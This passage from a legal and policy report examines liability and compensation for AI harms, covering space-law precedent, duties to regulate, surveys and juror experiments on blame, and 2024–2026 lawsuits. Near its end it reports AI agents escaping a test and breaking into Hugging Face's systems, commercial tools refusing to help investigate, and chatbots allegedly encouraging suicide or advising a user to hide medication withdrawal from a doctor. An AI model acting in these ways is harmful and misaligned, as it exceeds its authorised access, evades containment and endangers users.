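The main test came on 24 January 1978, when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, fell on northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris over a huge area. Nobody was hurt. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up, and claimed C$6,041,174.70, the part it would not have spent otherwise. The two governments argued about whether clean-up costs counted as damage under the convention. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half the claim and a fifth of the total cost, without admitting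 liability.

Canada recovered this money without having to show that Soviet engineers had been careless, but strict liability did not produce prompt or full payment. The convention provides for a claims commission if negotiations fail, but the commission's decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that.

A similar rule for AI would give home states a financial reason to supervise developers. American law already requires private launch companies to carry insurance, up to $500 million, partly because the government may have to pay foreign victims. Countries can track a satellite and usually know where it came from, but it is harder to say which country "launched" an AI agent if a developer trained the model in California, a host runs it in Ireland and a German firm sells it. If all three countries were jointly and severally liable, Ireland might have to pay the whole loss for a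 model it had never examined. Companies also make far more AI agents than governments make launches, so accepting the same liability for agents would cost governments much more.

### Is there already a duty to regulate AI?

Due diligence could still require more of governments than most now do. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle. Its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They argue that this is now a general principle of international law, that it applies beyond environmental matters, and that together with the human right to life it requires governments to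 act.

Their best support is a 2011 advisory opinion on state-sponsored companies that mine the deep seabed. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a sponsoring state's due diligence includes precaution, even where the science is incomplete, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Public warnings from the heads of AI companies would seem to meet that test. But those states had accepted duties under a treaty on the law of the sea, and no equivalent treaty covers dangerous AI.

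The claim that precaution is a general principle of law is harder to defend. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel said in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as one. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applied only to the environment. The ICJ's 2025 opinion on climate change, published after Druzin and colleagues' article, did not settle the matter. According to Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, the Court used precaution to help interpret other rules and did not discuss its separate legal status.

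The argument doesn't need precaution to be a separate rule, however. States already have a duty of due diligence, and precaution can help determine what counts as a reasonable effort. A government that hosts frontier developers could not then justify doing nothing by pointing out that experts disagree about the risk of extinction. The duty would not require any particular kind of regulation. One government might meet it by requiring developers to report incidents and submit to tests, while another might license every large model.

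Druzin and colleagues would go further and require developers to show that they fully understand a system's dangers before selling it. They draw partly on a dissenting opinion by Judge Weeramantry of the ICJ, who favoured shifting the burden of proof because the party creating a danger often holds most of the information about it. They concede that this version of precaution lacks enough international support, and in *Pulp Mills* (2010) the ICJ refused to infer such a shift from a treaty between Argentina and Uruguay. The requirement would also stop nearly all frontier releases if governments applied it literally, because developers don't fully understand the models they sell now.

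Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis argue that regulation should wait until regulators know more, because AI's benefits are certain while its existential risks are disputed. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of broad precaution, but one who accepts a large margin of safety against possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Sunstein still wants governments to achieve that margin as cheaply as possible. On his view, a government might reasonably require expensive security for the few models that could help someone build a biological weapon, but not for every chatbot.

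They bring in the right to life mainly because courts and committees that hear human rights complaints already exist, whereas it may be hard to find a tribunal with the power to hear a claim about precaution alone. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights drew on precaution when it held that Romania had failed to assess the dangers of a gold mine and inform the people living nearby. But the mine had already had a serious cyanide spill, so the danger was much less speculative than extinction. Access to these bodies is also most limited in the countries where it would be most useful. The United States does not let individuals complain to the UN committee that monitors the main treaty protecting the right to life, and China has not ratified the treaty.

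Precaution can help an affected state protect itself, even if it does not oblige a home state to act. In a dispute about asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on qualified scientists who hold a minority view. A country that restricted a foreign AI model to protect its hospitals could make a similar argument if the developer's home state challenged the restriction under trade law.

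### Sharing losses across borders

A duty to regulate would not compensate people already harmed. Tran therefore asks what a compensation scheme for AI could borrow from the handling of other international dangers, and sorts those dangers by how complex they are and how quickly people must respond.

Private insurance works best for simple losses with identifiable victims. The effects of a nuclear plant accident last for decades, so the state may have to back the insurers. Financial crises are complex and fast, and governments have responded with emergency cooperation, such as lending through the International Monetary Fund. Complex harms that build up slowly, such as environmental damage, are the hardest to compensate. AI can cause all four kinds of harm, so one fund would probably not suit them all.

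Tran finds that strict liability, pooled funds and channelling could all transfer to AI in principle, but that even simple cases become difficult when they cross a border. In one of the paper's examples, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a free American model, and the chatbot gives patients wrong information. Local courts can reach the firm, but the American developer's liability is unsettled. Countries also differ in whose law they apply, how much compensation they allow and how well their insurance markets work. A scheme that relied on private insurers could leave victims in the poorest countries with nothing.

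Tran does not propose a particular fund, because rivalry between leading states makes a binding agreement unlikely. That reasoning seems right for a treaty that would slow AI development. But states should find it easier to agree on a modest fund for cases like the hospital's, since a government gives up little military or commercial advantage by helping to pay for cancelled operations.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

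Countries would still have to decide how much each should contribute to such a fund. Climate negotiators have argued over a similar question since the early 1990s. They adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every state must help protect the climate but some must do more. The 1992 Rio Declaration based rich countries' greater responsibility on the pressure they put on the environment and on their money and technology. The UN climate convention of the same year mentioned "respective capabilities" in its statement of the principle, but not past contributions to the problem.

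The 1997 Kyoto Protocol applied the principle by setting emission targets for developed countries only. The 2015 Paris Agreement let governments avoid an argument they could not settle by having each country choose its own contribution and explain why it is fair.

In July 2025 the ICJ gave a non-binding advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. Rajamani, an Oxford law professor who was counsel for Vanuatu in the proceedings, thinks the opinion settled one long dispute. The Court said that a fair division of the burden takes account of past and current emissions and each country's present capabilities. It noted that developed countries had produced 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries 0.4%.

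The opinion also said that states with greater capabilities must meet a more demanding standard of due diligence, but it did not say the same of states that have caused more harm. Rajamani calls this omission telling, and notes that including past harm would have raised further questions, such as whether it mattered only for shared resources like the atmosphere or also when one country harms another. The hospital's case is of the second kind. The Court also declined to give especially vulnerable countries a different legal remedy from other injured states.

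She is cautious about what the opinion will achieve. Under the Paris Agreement, countries still judge the fairness of their own contributions, and the five-yearly review assesses only their collective progress. She thinks the Court's reasoning may have more effect outside the UN climate system, and litigants have already begun to use it in national courts.

The climate fund for loss and damage shows that governments can agree on a principle and then contribute little money. They agreed in 2022 to create the fund for countries that suffer the effects of climate change. By late 2025 they had pledged a little under $800 million and paid in roughly half. Contributions are voluntary, and when governments adopted the Paris Agreement they stated that its article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. The economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino estimated in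 2018 that such losses in developing countries would reach $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030, so all the pledges together would cover about one day of losses at the lower figure.

### Does the idea suit AI?

Some authors want to apply differentiated duties to AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, cites the climate convention as a model and proposes duties that depend on a country's level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation". Leading developers would be responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models, while the people and countries affected would have rights to supervise them. The Conference complains that developing countries now carry heavy compliance costs but have little influence over the rules. It cites a UN count in which 118 of the 193 member states had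 taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives.

Capability is a good reason to ask more of the states that host developers. They can inspect a laboratory, demand its test results and stop a release, while the government of the hospital's country may learn about the model only after the break-in. Past contribution is a weaker reason for now, because AI has no record of accumulated harm comparable to 170 years of greenhouse gas emissions, and the country that causes the worst accident may be one that enters the field later.

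A country's level of development could be a misleading guide to its AI duties. China counts as a developing country under the UN climate convention, but it also hosts frontier developers. Its technological capacity would increase its duties under the framework, while its claim to be a developing country might reduce them. The ICJ faced a similar problem with large emerging economies and placed them on a spectrum between developed states and the least developed. Rajamani reports that one judge, Xue Hanqin, objected that this middle group had no clear criteria and contained 110 countries. Basing AI duties on whether a country hosts frontier training, whatever its average income, could avoid much of that argument.

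Another worry is that calling AI safety everyone's responsibility asks too little of the leading states. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues raise it in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, about the broader idea that safety is a "global public good", which benefits every country and from which no country can be excluded. They warn that this description could make the developers and states with the most power to prevent harm less accountable. Their paper came before the framework and doesn't reject differentiated duties. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-wrote it and helped lead the work on the framework, so the two positions are evidently not far apart.

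Differentiated duties could even answer the objection if the rules named the few host states and specified what they must do. Vague duties that each government interprets for itself, as under the Paris Agreement, would be much easier to evade. A host state could declare its voluntary testing programme a fair contribution, and no one would have the authority to overrule it.

Lower safety standards for poorer countries could encourage what Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with easier rules. In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber held that developing states generally have the same duties as developed ones when they sponsor mining companies. It reasoned that companies from rich countries might otherwise set up in poor ones to escape strict rules. But it allowed that the precaution required of a state could depend partly on its capabilities.

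Any company that trains a frontier AI model should pass the same tests wherever it is based. It is better to differentiate between states by how much money and help they provide. The United States and China could pay most of the cost of a compensation fund and lend inspectors to a country that cannot yet examine such a model itself.

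## Surveys and experiments on whom people hold responsible

A liability rule is hard to keep if most people think it makes the wrong party pay. Voters can press legislators to change it, and American jurors, who usually decide each party's share of the fault, can weaken it case by case. Researchers have therefore asked AI experts, mock jurors and the general public whom they would hold responsible for harm from AI.

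### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Each expert had spent at least two years in a relevant job or made at least three substantial research contributions on AI risk. The team invited 826 people from its own database and on other participants' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other experts volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks.

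The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to weapons and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could add reasons. In October and November, they saw how the others had answered and could revise their ratings. A total of 214 people finished all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

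For each risk, the experts rated how responsible seven parties were for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) both had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. People affected by AI had median ratings of 2 or 3 for most risks. One expert explained that they "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Deployers were in between, with moderate to high ratings for many risks. Saeri and colleagues describe users' responsibility inconsistently, as at most moderate in their results but moderate to high in their discussion.

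The experts also rated how vulnerable each party was. Users and affected people mostly received 4 or 5 and developers 3 or 4, so the experts saw the people least responsible for a danger as the most vulnerable to it.

The experts rated each party separately, so a developer and a government could both be "primarily responsible" for the same risk. The ratings therefore don't show how to split the cost of a harm. If the panel gave the developer a 5 and the hospital a 2, that wouldn't mean the hospital should bear two-sevenths of its €10 million loss.

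### What the experts were rating

Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (how far a party should take the lead in addressing a risk), capability (how far it had the skills and resources to do so) and causal influence (how far it caused or contributed to the harm). The experts gave a single rating for all three.

That rating mixes forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility. Obligation and capability concern what a party should or could do next, while causing harm is a common reason to blame a party or make it pay afterwards. In the invented case, the careless deployer would score high on causal influence and low on capability, and the cloud host, which can switch the agent off, would score the reverse. An expert might give both companies a 3 for opposite reasons, and nobody could tell from the ratings which should pay the hospital and which should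 watch its customers more closely.

The experts were asked who should address each risk, so most of them probably had prevention in mind. Their ratings are therefore better evidence about who should test, monitor and regulate than about who should compensate victims. Saeri and colleagues call the high ratings for developers consistent with product liability, but the experts rated governments just as high, and product liability doesn't make governments pay.

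The experts agreed most about the parties they rated very high or very low. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the experts were within one point of the median and most chose the median itself. The ratings for developers of general-purpose models met this test for most risks. The experts disagreed more about parties with middling ratings, and many lawsuits over AI are likely to concern those parties.

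One expert thought that users should bear more responsibility for discrimination than developers. This expert argued that knife makers would end up selling blunt knives if they had to answer for stabbings. Another held cloud companies highly responsible for discrimination, because they influence how much it costs their customers to check a model for bias. Saeri and colleagues doubt that more data would settle such disputes, because the disputes depend on how much weight people give to direct and remote causes.

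The choice of experts may also have affected the results. Only nine said they worked for frontier AI companies and 12 for governments, so few of the ratings came from the two groups that were rated highest. About 79% of the experts were in Europe or North America. Trout and Kierans, who co-wrote the paper, have both argued for special liability rules for AI developers. Many of the paper's authors also sat on the panel, so it is not a fully independent check on proposals like Trout's and Kierans's.

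Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments had put the chance at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but that was for a much more extreme kind of catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary, concludes that AI needs rules and systems to enforce them. That may well be right, but the team did not ask the experts which measures would work.

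### Experiments with cars and bail decisions

Psychologists study blame more directly, by describing an accident and asking who was at fault. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues gave participants descriptions of crashes in which a pedestrian died and a human and a machine shared control of the car. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. They blamed the machine less than the human when both had made mistakes. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore put too little pressure on the makers of automated cars.

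In 2021 Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha ran two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 people each, and asked separately about eight kinds of responsibility. Participants blamed an AI about as much as a human who did the same task, but they gave the human more forward-looking responsibility. So people can separate blame from forward-looking responsibility when asked about each, which the Delphi experts had no chance to do.

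### When jurors cannot blame the AI

An AI system can't pay damages, so a juror who blames it has to assign that blame to another party. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people do this. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and taught them some of the tests courts use for fault. Each participant then judged two of four accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. After learning that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, they divided the fault again among the other three.

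In the first step, 36% of participants blamed the AI, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Some of the AI's blame then moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on the measure used.

The measure matters because a juror can increase the victim's share of the blame and still favour the victim. Suppose a juror first gives the victim 10%, the user 20%, the deployer 50% and the AI 20%. When the AI is no longer an option, the juror gives the victim 12%, the user 24% and the deployer 64%. The victim and the user bear more blame than before, but less than the 12.5% and 25% they would bear if the juror had increased everyone's share in proportion, so one could also say that the juror shifted blame towards the deployer.

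The study also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still available. Some participants may simply have changed their minds the second time.

Even small shifts can be expensive. Suppose the jury in the hospital's case wants to put 50% of the fault on the deployer, 30% on the wholesaler that used the agent and 20% on the AI, and the wholesaler is bankrupt.

| Who takes over the AI's 20% | Hospital recovers if each company owes only its own share | Hospital recovers under joint and several liability |
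|---|---|---|
| Deployer | €7 million | €10 million |
| Wholesaler | €5 million | €10 million |
| Hospital | €5 million | €8 million |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for companies and people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect the hospital if jurors shifted the AI's share of the blame to a bankrupt user. But if they shifted it to the hospital, the hospital would still lose €2 million, or its whole claim in the few American states where a victim with any share of the fault recovers nothing.

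If 1% of the fault would cost the victim everything, a sympathetic juror could prevent that result by writing down 0%. Nguyen and colleagues found little sign of this in the last step of their experiment. They taught about two-thirds of the participants, chosen at random, a rule with a sharp threshold, and taught the others only rules without one. Everyone then divided the fault again, using a calculator that showed what each party might have to pay. Participants rarely moved their answers across a threshold, and those who did never mentioned the rule or the money when they explained why.

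Real juries may adjust more than the experiment's participants did. According to Nguyen and colleagues, research by Best and Donohue found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than half the fault in states where doing so would bar the victim from any payment. Other differences between the states could explain this finding, but the experiment is also limited because its participants answered alone online, without debating other jurors or seeing the victim in court.

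Nguyen and colleagues also treated the developer and the deployer as a single party, because two corporations can divide responsibility by contract. This assumption fits large companies better than a deployer with twelve employees, which may have to accept whatever terms the developer offers.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which some versions of the story included a developer as well as a user. Adding the developer hardly changed how participants rated the AI, but it lowered their ratings of the user, most clearly when the AI had medium agency. Participants judged a developer that had skipped safety evaluations much like one that had ignored the results for profit. Raising the AI's agency from low to medium changed the ratings of the user and the AI, but not of the developer.

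If jurors reason as the participants did, the wholesaler in the invented case would benefit from having the developer in the courtroom, and the developer might gain little by stressing how independently its agent acted. The participants held developers responsible, whether or not philosophers are right that there can be a responsibility gap.

### Polls on liability

YouGov polled the British public after reports that AI systems had got into other organisations' computers during testing. Asked who was most responsible for such incidents, 56% chose the company that had built and deployed the AI, 14% the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems the AI had breached. On prevention, 64% supported making companies legally liable for damage caused by their AI, 61% supported stricter regulation of testing, and 24% favoured industry self-regulation.

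The 7% figure seems encouraging for the hospital, but jurors could still put some blame on victims. Someone who assigned 80% of the fault to the AI company and 20% to the hospital would still name the company in the poll.

Rankings can mislead in a similar way, because a person can think a platform is responsible without thinking it is the most responsible. In March 2026, 1,000 American adults ranked four parties by how responsible they were for AI content. Only 12.4% gave first place to the platform where the content was posted, which explains the title of Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026). But another 32.5% ranked the platform second, and just 21.5% ranked it last.

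The wording of the answers matters too. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults by the advocacy group Demand Progress, asked respondents which opinion on "liability protections for AI companies" came closest to their own. Most (59%) chose the view that people who suffer from "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" should be able to hold developers or deployers liable. Another 20% chose the view that Congress should protect companies whose AI causes unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". The remaining 21% were unsure.

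The weapon example makes protection sound reckless, and the question offered no middle option, such as liability only for careless companies. If the example had been an AI system that helped a doctor but missed a tumour, more people would probably have favoured protection. The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports that 73% of voters want AI companies held liable for harms from technology they create. Part of the difference between 73% and 59% may come from how the questions were worded.

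Even with these flaws, the polls suggest that a law shielding AI companies from lawsuits would be unpopular unless it gave victims another way to get compensation, as the American vaccine programme does. They don't show that liability is fair or that it makes companies more careful. A respondent can support liability without considering that a developer might drop a useful medical feature to avoid lawsuits. The polls also covered only Britain and the United States, so they left out most of the people at risk of harm from AI.

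The results also don't show whether people would hold careful companies liable as well as careless ones. Someone who wants AI companies to be liable might prefer the Hawley–Murphy bill, which exempts developers that had reasonable safeguards, or Trahan's draft, which does not. Pollsters would learn more by describing the hospital's €10 million loss, explaining that every company had taken reasonable care, and asking who should pay.

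## Lawsuits and incidents from 2024 to 2026

The people in these surveys judged imagined accidents, and jurors have rarely judged actual harm from AI because the best-known lawsuits have settled or are still at an early stage. The cases still show which victims reach court and, in one instance, what happens to them when the developer runs out of money.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Sewell had become attached to a character on the company's app, Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), Garcia alleged that the company neither told a parent nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's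 technology and rehired its founders two months before the suit.

In 2025, the judge let Garcia pursue product liability claims over the app's design, but not over the ideas it expressed. Character argued that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech, which the judge declined to accept at such an early stage. Google argued that the app was not its product, but the judge let Garcia try to prove that Google had supplied a component of it. That decision mattered in practice because Google could afford to pay damages.

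The line between design and ideas is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is plainly design, but harder to apply to a model that has learned to keep lonely users talking. That tendency is a design choice, but it reaches the user only as words. A trial might have shown where the line falls, but in January 2026 Character and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on terms that are not public. Settling spared the families the risk of losing, but it left only one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which other courts are free to ignore. States have adopted the ruling's vocabulary anyway. In its complaint against Character, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) calls the chatbot a "product" from the start.

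OpenAI faces similar suits. Matt and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The San Francisco Standard's *Family blames Sam Altman, ChatGPT for teen son's suicide* (2025) reports their allegations that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that Altman moved up the release of GPT-4o to get ahead of Google, which cut months of safety testing to a week. If they can prove the second allegation, a jury could find carelessness without understanding how the model works.

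OpenAI denied causing the death, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Those warnings could help OpenAI by showing that a safeguard was working, or help the plaintiffs by showing that the system had detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who died in February, sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October 2026. Wan had epilepsy and worried that her medication was hurting her in job interviews. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, her parents allege that ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision but then planned her withdrawal from the drug without any, advised her to hide this from a doctor and explained away her symptoms. They accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without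 a licence. Wan raised concerns about the plan at least 158 times, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026).

Causation will be difficult to prove. The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which also kills people who take their medication. In a civil court, the family must show only that stopping the drug more likely than not caused the death. If such deaths struck one patient in a thousand each year on medication and five in a thousand off it, four out of five deaths among those who stopped would be due to stopping, which would be enough. If stopping raised the risk only to 1.5 in a thousand, the share would be one in three, and the family would lose on this point. They must also show that she would not have stopped without ChatGPT. They have unusually good evidence on that question, since she and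 the chatbot exchanged more than 270,000 messages.

Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over claims ChatGPT advised Amazon engineer* reports that the family wants a hard limit on advice about prescribing medication. They point out that OpenAI enforces its limits on reproducing copyrighted text more strictly than its limits on medical advice. The comparison is shrewd because it suggests that a safer design was feasible. Under California law, once plaintiffs show that a product's design caused the injury, the company can be required to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. OpenAI could reply that a complete ban would stop people from asking whether two common painkillers are safe together. It would be harder for the company to oppose a narrower rule that the model must stop helping with a withdrawal plan once the user reports possible seizures.

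OpenAI called the circumstances "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after the estimated date of Wan's death. Better models may protect future users, but what OpenAI owes this family is a separate question. Lawyers may argue about whether a jury should hear of the improvements. California bars plaintiffs from using later precautions to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) its Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict product liability cases.

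Press reports on the Wan case still described the Raines' claims as allegations and mentioned no verdict or settlement. By November 2026, at least eight states were also suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children and adults, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

### When the developer runs out of money

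Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under a court's supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the company blamed legal expenses and the cost of computing power and staff, and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

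The lawsuits probably didn't bankrupt Character.AI by themselves. Its monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million, while computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relies on 404 Media's account of the chief executive's declaration. A company in that position resembles Shavell's judgment-proof injurer, which has little to lose from an award of damages.

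A bankruptcy filing normally stops private lawsuits against the company. Injured people become unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains after secured lenders, bankruptcy costs and certain other debts are paid. The court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. The buyer would get the app without the old lawsuits, and claimants would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds instead.

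Character.ai may not have much money to pay what it owes. A new company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for its app and business, and Disney won a licence to some of its technology for $20 million. Character.ai values the Smirks and Pangs bid at over $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), but only $24.7 million of that is cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Together, the two deals would bring in $44.7 million in cash. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* puts the company's estimated liabilities at $50 million to $100 million.

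Suppose $14.7 million of the cash goes to creditors with priority, and the other $30 million is shared among unsecured claims of $100 million. Each unsecured creditor gets 30 cents on the dollar. Now suppose a Florida family that has not settled wins $20 million, with 70% of the fault assigned to Character and 30% to Google. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Google would owe only $6 million. The family would collect $4.2 million of Character's $14 million share, for a total of $10.2 million, about half of its award. Under joint and several liability, it could collect the full $20 million from Google. The family could also collect more if Character has enough liability insurance.

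The families who settled in January may also have to wait for payment alongside Character's other creditors if it has not paid its part. At the first bankruptcy hearing, nine months later, Character had reached only preliminary settlements with five families. It told the court that it hopes to resolve all the claims against it together. It could not use the bankruptcy to force families to give up their claims against Google, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) that a bankruptcy plan cannot release third parties without the claimants' consent.

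Much of Character's value had left the company before most of the families sued. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in its 2024 deal, and much of it went to Character's investors. The cash from the two bankruptcy sales is less than 2% of that sum. Under the benefit principle, those investors would be among the first to contribute, even if the 2024 payment was proper, but company law normally protects them.

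People who discover their injuries late may also go unpaid, because a bankruptcy court sets a deadline for claims and the money may be gone by the time they come forward. In 2016, a federal appeals court let some owners of General Motors cars sue the company that had bought GM's business, even though the sale was "free and clear" of claims against the old GM. The court made this exception because the old GM had known about a dangerous ignition switch and had not given the owners proper notice of the sale. A former Character user could try the same argument.

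State attorneys general have focused on Character.AI's remaining users. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that 42 of them opposed a sale that included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Character now says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The attorneys general have secured some protection for those children, but removing data from the sale may also lower the price and leave less money for injured families.

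In early December, the judge had still not approved the sales. On 3 December, the attorneys general asked to postpone the next week's hearing by seven days (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). The unsecured creditors' committee had also subpoenaed Character's former chief executive, who now works for Disney (Zigterman, 2026, *Disney CTO Subpoenaed As Character.AI Sale Hearing Looms*).

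### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The four-and-a-half-day break-in in Hilbert's example was at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had carried it out during a test. According to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not notice what its agent had done until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

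Hugging Face, the victim, paid for the emergency response. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that the company first tried commercial AI tools, which refused to examine the attack because they couldn't tell an investigation from an attack. Hugging Face used a freely available Chinese model instead.

Rather than sue, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the models had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to build defences. OpenAI has since published a technical report and independent reviews, which partly meet the request for records but are less useful to outside researchers than complete records would be. It had not publicly agreed to provide the computing power by the end of July, and no such commitment has been reported since.

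Delangue's request would pay for prevention more than repair. Most of the benefit would go to people with no connection to Hugging Face, which would still bear its own costs. The request could still have achieved more than a lawsuit. A court would have limited damages mostly to Hugging Face's provable losses, which may have been far below $100 million, and the two companies would have spent years arguing about whether anyone at OpenAI intended the access. But unlike a lawsuit, the request was something OpenAI could ignore without penalty.

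Delangue called the break-in the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent and treated it as a problem for the whole field. Some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment, which would make it mainly OpenAI's error. Both explanations could be right, since agents from several companies may try to get around obstacles while each company remains responsible for containing its own. When California sued, OpenAI argued in its defence that the state had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

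The industry-wide explanation is a weak excuse for the harm already done. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the appeals court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If every laboratory knew that agents might escape from tests, OpenAI can hardly say the danger was unforeseeable. The explanation is more persuasive as a reason for other developers to share the cost of research on containment.

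#### A lawsuit without the victim

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Hugging Face is not a party. LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI from accessing computers without authorisation, through its agents or otherwise, and does not ask for damages, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

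LASST isn't asking for money because of the law it is suing under. California's anti-hacking statute gives a claim for damages to the computer's owner or lessee, here Hugging Face. LASST therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice because it breaks another law. Under that law, private plaintiffs can get a court order and the return of money the defendant took from them, but not damages.

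LASST must first show that it lost money or property itself. It argues that it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the hack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the association had spent staff time helping doctors respond to an insurer's policy. The court did not count the costs of preparing a lawsuit, so the outcome may depend on what LASST's staff were doing.

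Proving knowledge may be a bigger difficulty. LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but LASST still has to prove that someone whose knowledge counts as the company's had the required knowledge. The order LASST wants would also forbid only "knowingly" causing unauthorised access, so OpenAI could argue that another unexpected escape did not break it. An order requiring particular safeguards during tests would be easier to enforce, though a judge would need expert help to write one.

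#### The states

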